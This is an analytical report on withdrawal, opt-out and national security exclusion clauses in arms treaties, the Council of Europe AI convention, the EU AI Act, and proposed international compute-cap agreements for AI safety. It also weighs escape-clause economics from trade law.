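Several governments with civil nuclear industries, including West Germany and Italy, were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever. The NPT's negotiators offered them a withdrawal clause, Article X, and an initial term of 25 years, which the members extended indefinitely in 1995. A permanent treaty without an exit would probably have started with fewer members, and the countries that stayed out might have been the ones most able to build a weapon.

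Kolb worries that barring states from leaving the mine-ban treaty during a conflict may discourage others from joining similar treaties. Azerbaijan attributes its absence from the treaty to Armenia's military posture, and Armenia has made its own participation depend on its neighbours, according to a document of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2025). A right to withdraw that is suspended when fighting starts is of little use to governments in that position. Yet Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, knowing that it could not leave until the fighting stopped.

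States have also joined treaties that have no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed, because the treaty did not provide for withdrawal. North Korea later resumed sending reports on its compliance. The covenant does let governments suspend some rights in a public emergency, as long as they notify the other parties and go no further than the situation strictly requires. The NPT, by contrast, allows withdrawal but has no exception for building a bomb.

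## National security exclusions in existing AI agreements and laws

The first binding treaty on AI and the EU's AI Act both exclude security uses from the start. A government can therefore keep those uses outside the rules without announcing anything, whereas it usually has to announce its withdrawal to escape an arms treaty. In practice, each government decides which of its own activities count as security.

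### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024 and would require governments to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

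The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, without that understanding. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the defence wording comes from the Council's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

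Under the explanatory report, the security exclusion is fairly narrow. The convention still covers a dual-use system to the extent that its intended use is unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security interests are at stake. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, and the convention does not define national security.

The negotiators had tighter wording in front of them. The draft of December 2023, from the Council of Europe (2023), contained three main approaches:

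- A party need not apply the convention to AI that protects "essential" national security interests, if the activities comply with international law.
- The convention does not limit measures that a party "determines are necessary" for its national security. This was a self-judging clause, although the measures still had to comply with international law.
- A party may restrict particular provisions if its activities are necessary to protect essential security interests and comply with international law. An outside reviewer could have tested this.

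The final text contains neither "essential" nor "necessary", so an activity only has to be related to national security to be excluded. The drafters also replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the "if" wording, a government that used AI to spy unlawfully on journalists would have lost the exclusion. The final wording may merely restate duties that government already has.

No outside body can rule on a doubtful claim. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. They must report on how they apply the convention to public authorities and companies, but they need not report on the activities they have excluded. The other parties cannot tighten the exclusion by majority vote, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

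### A choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government must address the risks but can choose how. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

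According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the convention's obligations to companies and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations through its AI Act. The two options may differ little in practice. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to distinguish them clearly, and Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that such unclear terms undermine legal certainty.

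### Who asked for the exclusions

The first drafts covered companies directly, but the negotiators removed that coverage in July 2023. By January 2024 the talks were deadlocked. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. They wanted companies covered only if their government opted them in, while the EU wanted companies covered by default, with governments allowed to opt them out.

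According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based on interviews with people involved, the American approach largely prevailed. The European Commission secured the duty to make a declaration. American negotiators had little room to concede more because Congress had passed no general AI law and the president's existing powers reached mainly federal agencies.

The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees recalled that the United States wanted the convention to cover security uses, so that a government like China's could not join and then exempt its own abuses. EU member states refused, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member, and they never gave the Commission a mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually gave way.

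This account depends on the memories of people with a stake in it. Stoyanova notes that the governments' positions remain confidential. Governments also kept civil society groups out of the drafting sessions, at American request according to Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But the account fits the result, since each side kept out of the treaty what its own law left unregulated.

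### Criticism and defence

In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), about a hundred organisations and a number of academics objected to both exclusions and warned that companies would receive "a blank check". The Council of Europe's own conference of non-governmental organisations (CINGO) made the most precise criticism of the security exclusion. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights already lets governments restrict some rights for national security, as long as the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. A government with a real need could therefore meet that test. CINGO proposed either writing the test into the AI convention or not mentioning national security.

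Defenders of the exclusion can answer that human rights treaties still bind governments in security matters. This is a substantial answer for European states, because people can take surveillance complaints to the European Court of Human Rights. It is weaker for the United States, Canada or Japan, which that court cannot judge, a problem CINGO had raised. The defence exclusion also leaves some of the most dangerous uses of AI outside the convention. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* cites Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who observed that the convention would not affect how Israel uses AI to select targets in Gaza.

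The other defence is that a looser treaty attracts more members. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France and many other EU states thought broad participation more important than an ambitious text. So far the concessions have brought more signatures than ratifications. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not one. It was therefore not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

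### Three ways around the EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly. The EU adopted it partly because it feared that its members would adopt conflicting AI rules, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The Act rests mainly on Article 114, so it needed only a qualified majority of ministers. It contains three provisions that release someone from the common rules, each in a very different way.

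| Provision | Effect | Who decides | Duration | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, Article 2(3) | No duties under the Act | In practice, the user or its government | No limit | None in the Act |
| Derogation, Article 46 | Use before certification | A national authority | Until the assessment is complete | Other members and the Commission can object |
| Safeguard procedure, Articles 79 to 81 | Restricts a risky system | A national authority | Provisional at first | The Commission decides if anyone objects |

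The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military systems but did not mention national security, which member states insisted on adding. The final Act excludes systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*). The exclusion applies whatever kind of entity is involved, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service also benefits.

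The word "exclusively" matters most for systems with several uses. Under the preamble passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a company that sells a system for both national security and police work must make it comply with the Act. An intelligence service can still use that system for national security without following the Act's rules on use. If a service lends a purely military system to the police, the police use brings it under the Act.

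Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national authority may allow a high-risk system into use before it has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* lists the exceptional reasons that permit this: public security, life and health, the environment, and key industrial or infrastructural assets. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the derogation mostly saves time. Other governments and the Commission then have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, the police can start using a system before requesting authorisation, but if the authority refuses, they must stop and discard the results.

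The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so such permission will be needed later than first planned.

The safeguard procedure lets a government be stricter. Suppose French inspectors find that a recruitment system breaks the Act by discriminating against women. They order the company to correct or withdraw it, normally giving it no more than 15 working days. If the company does nothing, France can ban the system provisionally and must notify the Commission and the other member states, which generally have three months to object. If no one objects, the ban counts as justified. Otherwise, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether to end the French ban or extend restrictions to the whole EU. The procedure therefore lets France protect people at once while limiting how long it can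 keep a ban that is really a trade barrier.

Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets inspectors check a company's claim that its system is not high-risk, and fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a government that wrongly classifies a system as serving national security.

### What EU courts have said about invoking national security

Courts may limit how far states can rely on national security exclusions. French and Belgian laws required telecoms companies to keep data on everyone's communications, and several governments argued that EU law did not apply because the aim was national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that merely invoking national security does not release a state from EU law. It could review these laws because they imposed duties on companies that an EU directive already regulated.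 The directive would not have covered surveillance that a state carried out itself without imposing duties on companies.

The judges allowed governments to order general retention of the data when facing a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order had to be limited in time and open to review by a court or independent body. In 2022, in case C-140/20, the court refused to let governments treat serious crime as equivalent to a threat to national security.

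Verfassungsblog argues that the AI Act's exclusion conflicts with this case law and that a future ruling could reconcile the two. The court may find that difficult, because in 2020 it could rely on the companies' role, whereas the AI Act excludes security uses regardless of who carries them out. Judges can more easily decide that a particular use is ordinary policing, or that a system does not serve national security exclusively. They can also apply other laws, such as data protection rules.

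### Could a member use Article 114 against the Act?

Under Article 114, the Commission approves only national rules that are stricter than the EU's, so the article would not help a government that wants looser AI rules. A government could keep a stricter rule that predates the AI Act if it proved a major need such as health or public security, but few countries had AI laws when the EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

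A new national rule would have to rest on new evidence about the environment or the working environment and address a problem specific to the country. Upper Austria's ban on genetically modified crops failed this test. A limit on software that sets the pace of warehouse work might conceivably pass, but a ban on models that help people make biological weapons almost certainly would not, since every country shares that danger.

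The Act itself allows some stricter national rules, which reduces the need for Article 114. Member states may give workers more protection against AI that their employers use, and may restrict remote biometric identification more than the Act does. For a sudden danger from a particular product, the safeguard procedure is much faster than an application under Article 114.

### One system, two users

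Suppose an interior ministry buys software that searches recorded footage from railway stations for a particular face. The police use it to find robbery suspects, and the intelligence service uses it to follow suspected foreign agents. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the police will usually need authorisation for such searches, will have to document each one, and may not search without a link to a crime. The Act will impose none of these duties on the intelligence service.

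To avoid the police rules, the ministry could buy the software in the name of the intelligence service and have its officers run searches for the police. It could also buy a version with a contract that mentions only national security, then give police officers accounts. Or it could record a search for the organisers of a road blockade as protection against a threat to the state. This last claim is easier to make under the convention's looser wording, which only requires the search to be related to national security. American nurseries used the quarantine label in a similar way when they fumigated soil.

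The search logs would be the best evidence, because they could show who requested each search, the case number, the suspected offence and who received the result. If 9,000 of 10,000 searches in a year carried police case numbers, the system would not be serving national security exclusively, whoever owned the computers. Contracts, user accounts and training manuals could confirm this, as could court files in which a match led to a shoplifting charge. A few such court cases would prove little, because an investigation into a foreign spy may uncover an ordinary fraud.

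This evidence is harder to obtain because the authority that enforces the AI Act has no power over an excluded system. The intelligence service can therefore refuse to show the authority the logs needed to determine whether the exclusion applies. A court or a parliamentary committee with access to secret information could make that determination instead. It would need only a reliable count of searches by purpose and recipient, not the names of the people under surveillance.

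### Military AI in 2026

Governments have begun to discuss the military uses that the convention and the AI Act leave out, but only in political texts. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on military AI. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages governments to share information about their oversight, where national security allows. Neither the United States nor China signed. The declaration is not legally binding, so governments have little need for an exclusion if they don't want to follow it.

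President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. In a television interview on 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, which is a much wider promise. No written statement shows which version the two presidents accepted.

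In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the 2026 understanding would work or be monitored. They have yet to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. If an AI system ordered drones to destroy one radar station, the attacker could call the operation minor even if the victim saw it as the start of a war. An officer who approved 500 targets in a minute would still be "involved". Each government can therefore exempt an operation by choosing its own definitions, without invoking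 any opt-out clause.

The understanding may still be a useful starting point, since the two countries reached it while the United States was tightening its restrictions on AI chips. Bessent had earlier met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to set up a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two governments could use that dialogue to agree on definitions before an incident forces them to argue over what a term means.

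## Opt-out and exit terms in proposed AI safety agreements

Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI has no written terms, so it has no exit terms. Researchers have drafted far more detailed agreements, most of them built around a compute cap, which limits the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The two proposals that cover withdrawal in most detail would let a state leave the agreement but not opt out of individual rules. A rival approach, a standards body like those for aviation and banking, would let states depart from individual rules, but they would face consequences for doing so.

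### A cap that two governments control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete treaty text, the strictest of these proposals. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with current methods.

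The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. This is a low cap, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of each operation every year. The draft also restricts research on such algorithms.

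To make the cap enforceable, the draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their rated speed, would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, controls the cap. MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two countries. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the cap immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. Amendments to the treaty also take effect once the council agrees. Other treaty members may only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement can adapt faster if few governments have to approve changes.

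This proposed agreement is stricter on its members than the shipping convention, under which 38 governments could in theory bind 167. Suppose a South Korean company plans a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations. Even under the original cap, it needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, and either can refuse. If the council then lowers the cap to 10^23, the company has to abandon the run. South Korea has no vote on the change and no right to object, so it must comply or leave the treaty.

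The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and may let them exceed the cap under supervision. Either council member can veto an exemption. As with methyl bromide, a state has to ask first, but approval depends on whether the activity is safe rather than how badly the country needs it. South Korea could apply for an exemption to train a large medical model, but feeling threatened by a neighbour would not be grounds for one.

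A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. Its council has 15 members, of whom five are the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten are elected. A majority of those voting can change the cap, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The other members could outvote both the United States and China, and neither would have a right to object.

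The companion draft also handles military secrets differently from the Council of Europe's AI convention, which excludes national defence. The draft would keep an army's computers under the cap but have inspectors adapt their methods to how sensitive a group of chips is for national security.

A national opt-out is hard to reconcile with MIRI's reasoning. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If they are right, exempting one state could make the whole treaty fail, as it could with a nuclear weapons treaty.

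### Leaving without the chips

The MIRI draft includes a withdrawal clause that copies the "supreme interests" wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but requires 12 months' notice instead of three.

During those 12 months, the withdrawing state must either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the council approves or make them permanently unusable. The technical body and the council supervise this process. Other members must be able to certify that the state will be unable to train a model above the cap once it has left.

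Even then, the treaty's enforcement provisions apply to it. If credible evidence shows that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence, members may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions. The council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could hardly condemn a strike by the United States or China.

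A state that left the agreement would escape inspections but not, in practice, the ban. It would also lose members' permission to keep running existing models on monitored chips. The exit clause is therefore nearly useless as a pretext for building a forbidden model. It is equally useless to a government with a genuine reason to leave, because nobody examines the reason and the consequences are the same either way.

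Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. They point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT. They acknowledge finding little precedent for such duties in earlier withdrawal clauses.

The duties would be hardest to enforce against the two governments on the council. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, American companies would have to disable their largest data centres or move the chips somewhere China had agreed to. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and suggest stronger ones. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also keep important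 AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it.

### The case for four months' notice

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also assumes a compute cap but concentrates on how it should end. Finke surveyed earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none specifies what must be achieved for the treaty to end. Their exit terms mainly cover states that want to leave early.

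Notice periods for leaving treaties vary widely. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of warships, had the strictest terms. No government could end it for about 14 years, after which any one of them could end it for everyone with two years' notice.

Finke proposes four criteria for judging the conditions under which members would raise or lift a cap, in this order of importance:

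- Accuracy is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
- Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks or benefits.
- Verifiability is whether all members can tell that the condition has been met.
- Precedent is whether a similar condition has worked in earlier treaties.

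A right to withdraw because of extraordinary events scores high on sovereignty, medium on precedent and low on the other two criteria. Finke still recommends one, mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up with its members. A government that sees no lawful way out may also be more likely to break the agreement.

Finke bases the length of the notice period on a scenario in which China and the NATO countries have joined, and a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months, while the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke chose four months so that a member could give notice when construction began and be free of the cap by the time the outsider could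 start training.

Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. By Finke's account, it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared in a 2010 study.

Finke's choice also depends on a much higher cap than MIRI's, roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a leading training run. At half speed, 1,000 H100 chips could reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks. An outsider could reach that cap without building a giant data centre, so four months could be too long for a member trying to stay ahead. Finke recognises that the calculation changes if smaller facilities are enough or construction speeds up.

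If no outsider could develop leading AI models, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. A member would then usually need every other member's consent to leave. Finke suggests that an outsider overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances. But negotiators who had discussed that danger would struggle to claim later that they had not foreseen it.

A government that wanted to leave Finke's agreement might also wait for it to expire after five years, without having to declare an emergency. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. None of the seven kinds of condition that Finke compares would give one state a limited exemption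 while it stayed in the agreement.

### What a leaving state could build

The two notice periods, 4 and 12 months, have almost opposite purposes. Finke wants a member to be able to respond quickly enough to an outsider, while MIRI wants the remaining members to have time to make sure the departing state cannot build anything dangerous. The table shows what each period allows, depending on whether the state may keep its chips.

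| | Four months' notice | Twelve months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps its chips and may add more | One leading data centre, if it matches the fastest construction so far | A gigawatt data centre, if it meets the fastest schedule now planned |
| The state must give up its large chip clusters | Nothing lawful, but inspectors have little time to check | Nothing lawful, and inspectors have a year to check |

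Finke's proposal belongs in the top left and MIRI's in the bottom right. Four months would probably be too short for MIRI's terms. The companion draft gives governments 120 days at the start of the treaty just to find their large clusters and gather them in monitored facilities.

A longer notice period gives the other members more warning, but if the withdrawing state keeps its chips, it also gives that state more time to build. A compute cap limits training, so unless the treaty also controls chips, a government can lawfully spend the whole period building data centres. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment use as much again, a gigawatt could power about 700,000 of these chips. Running at half speed, they would reach MIRI's training cap in about 48 minutes. Whether the state keeps its chips therefore matters much more than whether the notice period is four months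 or twelve.

The other members also need time to decide whether to leave. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American advances so closely. If China gave notice under Finke's terms and the United States took two months to respond, American companies would remain under the cap two months longer than Chinese ones. That could use up about a third of the current lead. Under the whaling convention, members can respond to a withdrawal by leaving on the same date. Neither Finke nor MIRI proposes such a right, although it would remove most of this disadvantage.

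### Permission instead of an opt-out

Some proposals would allow training above a threshold if the developer meets certain conditions. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a "conditional" treaty that would require audits of the model and of the company's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if they judged the risk unacceptable. A company would get permission by showing that its work was safe enough, without its government having to claim a vital national need.

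In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a multinational consortium called MAGIC, whose member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in the consortium's own laboratory.

According to Finke, many AI companies say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety but that competitors would overtake them. A single joint project would remove that pressure and let governments decide together how fast to proceed. No member could use the exemption alone, so a government could not cite its own security as a reason to build a rival system.

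Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, and putting scientists from many countries in one laboratory would not change that. They would accept a cautious, internationally monitored project later, as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

Finke also sees political problems. The laboratory could become powerful compared with any of its member states. The exemption is meant to prevent national opt-outs, but if the treaty made the end of the cap depend on a particular country joining the project, that country would have something close to a veto, because it could keep the cap in force for everyone by staying out.

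### Departing from a standard at a price

Trager (2026), who helps lead Oxford University's AI governance initiative, sees little hope at present of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months through a summit declaration.

Members would agree on safety standards and write them into national law. These might require outside evaluations of AI models, or allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop the process. The body would assess countries rather than send inspectors into companies. For example, it could read American laws and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents. It would also collect data from the firms that supply computing power, which could help show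 whether a government enforces its published rules.

The idea builds on *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues that proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. Member states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

Civil aviation shows how such a system can accommodate a state that disagrees with one standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference. When a standard is amended, the state has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. The state does not need approval and can maintain the difference indefinitely.

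A country that notifies a difference can still face restrictions abroad. Under Article 33, countries must recognise one another's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If a government relaxes its airworthiness rules, some countries may stop letting its planes land. Similarly, if a government notified the standards body for AI that it does not require outside evaluations of certain models, other countries could refuse to let those models be sold. But an AI system, unlike an aircraft, can do harm in a country that has not admitted it.

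Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay from November 2026, argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Governments kept nuclear technology under tight control from the beginning, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. ICAO's rules have also adapted as aircraft changed from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves.

Trager relies more on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration, not a treaty. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It can also act quickly, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

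The FATF puts countries with inadequate laws or enforcement on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Its members must require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted countries. A bank that handles a risky customer badly can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments, so many banks stop doing business in those countries. Greylisting raises costs and discourages investment, while blacklisting largely cuts a country off from the world's financial system.

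The AI equivalent would be losing trade in AI products and the inputs needed to make them. The Netherlands could refuse to sell a listed country the machines that print advanced chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Other members could stop buying AI services from the listed country's companies.

Under this system a country could leave a standard out of its laws and accept the consequences, without invoking supreme interests or waiting out a notice period. It could regain its access by adopting the standard later. Losing access is much easier to reverse than disabling every large data centre. But a listing would depend on whether the country met the standards, not why it departed from them, so a government with a good reason could lose as much as one protecting its AI industry.

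### Britain's plan for a G20 compact

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on standards of this kind. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to reach an agreement on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

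IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* calls the planned AI agreement the "Manchester Compact", after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham set out four principles for it: humans should keep control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology. None of these principles covers how a government could depart from a standard or leave the compact.

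It may be too early for opt-out and exit terms. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, which summarises reporting by Politico. Some in the British government favour two stages. The first would consist of technical standards, many already under discussion, that AI companies could largely supervise themselves. The second would be a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, that Britain needs both countries on board.

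The first stage might not need an opt-out, because standards supervised by companies would not bind governments. Negotiators of a formal agreement would have to decide whether to include one. An exit clause might be one of the few concessions Britain could offer a reluctant United States or China without weakening the standards for everyone else.

There is little time to negotiate. The AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami later in December. A former British G20 negotiator expects detailed talks only in 2027, and expects the meetings up to March to shape what leaders will try to agree on. Burnham told the committee that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late.

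## Whether an opt-out would protect genuine interests or undermine an AI safety standard

Research on trade agreements gives some reason to doubt the objection that governments would use an opt-out in Britain's planned AI compact, or in any other safety standard, whenever the standard became inconvenient. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that agreements are easier to reach and last longer if they contain an escape clause, which lets a state suspend its commitments without breaking or leaving the agreement. Using the clause must carry some penalty, or states would use it all the time.

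### A price that screens out pretexts

In one model of trade agreements, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each is sometimes tempted to raise them, depending on how hard its own firms lobby that year, which nobody can predict. Without an escape clause, both governments comply only because one violation would end the agreement permanently. A government under unusually heavy pressure violates it anyway, and cooperation ends even if both sides would have liked to resume it a year later. With a clause, that government can raise its tariffs temporarily, accept a known penalty and return to the agreement.

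Suppose that departing from a standard is worth 2 to a state in an ordinary year and 10 in a year of real need, while its future membership is worth 8. Without an opt-out clause, departing means losing membership, so the state complies in ordinary years and leaves in the first year of real need. Now add a clause that permits departure with a penalty of 5. Using it in an ordinary year would leave the state 3 worse off, so a government with only a pretext complies. In a year of real need, the state gains 5 by using the clause and remains a member.

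Nobody has to examine the state's reasons, which is useful because other governments often cannot tell whether a departure is worth 2 or 10 to that state. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyses this situation, in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces.

The penalty for using the clause has to be roughly right. If it were 1, the state would use the clause every year. If it were 9, a state in real need would do better to leave the standard, because leaving would put it 2 ahead and using the clause would put it only 1 ahead.

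Governments do seem to prefer the less burdensome trade remedy. A government can avoid the compensation or retaliation that comes with import relief under Article XIX of GATT by imposing an anti-dumping duty, a tariff on goods that foreign firms sell at less than fair value. Governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Rosendorff and Milner put the uses of anti-dumping law at over 2,000 between 1970 and about 2001. The two remedies have different conditions, so the wish to avoid compensation or retaliation probably explains only part of the gap.

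### When an honest departure still does too much harm

The example so far leaves out the harm a departure does to other members. The table adds that harm and shows the net result for the whole group, including the departing state. The price of 5 cancels out because one member pays it and the others receive it.

| Harm to other members from each use | Departure on a pretext (worth 2) | Departure in real need (worth 10) |
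|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +9 |
| 5 | −3 | +5 |
| 30 | −28 | −20 |

If the harm is 1, the group gains even when a state opts out on a pretext, so screening hardly matters. If the harm is 5, screening matters a great deal, because pretexts leave the group worse off while real needs still leave it better off. If the harm is 30, the price works as intended, since only a state in real need pays it, but the group still loses 20 each time.

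A sincere opt-out leaves the group worse off whenever the harm to others exceeds 10. The threshold falls to 5 if the burden attached to opting out consists of paperwork or delay, which hurts the departing state but compensates nobody.

Raising the price to 30 would make the state pay for all the harm it does, but no state would pay 30 for something worth 10, so it would leave instead. The other members could make leaving less attractive, as MIRI's draft treaty does by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. They could also meet the state's need in another way, by giving it help that is worth 10 to it, which is worthwhile if they would otherwise lose 30.

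An unlikely harm can be as bad on average as a certain one. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster with a loss of 3,000 also gives an average loss of 30. Such a departure would turn out fine 99 times in 100, so after a few of them governments might wrongly conclude that the clause was safe.

### Evidence from trade and treaty design

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether states promise more when they have a way out. They compared states that had anti-dumping laws, and could therefore use the WTO's main escape route, with states that did not. Governments that join the WTO are also more likely to adopt such laws. After correcting for this, the study found that states with anti-dumping laws were significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice.

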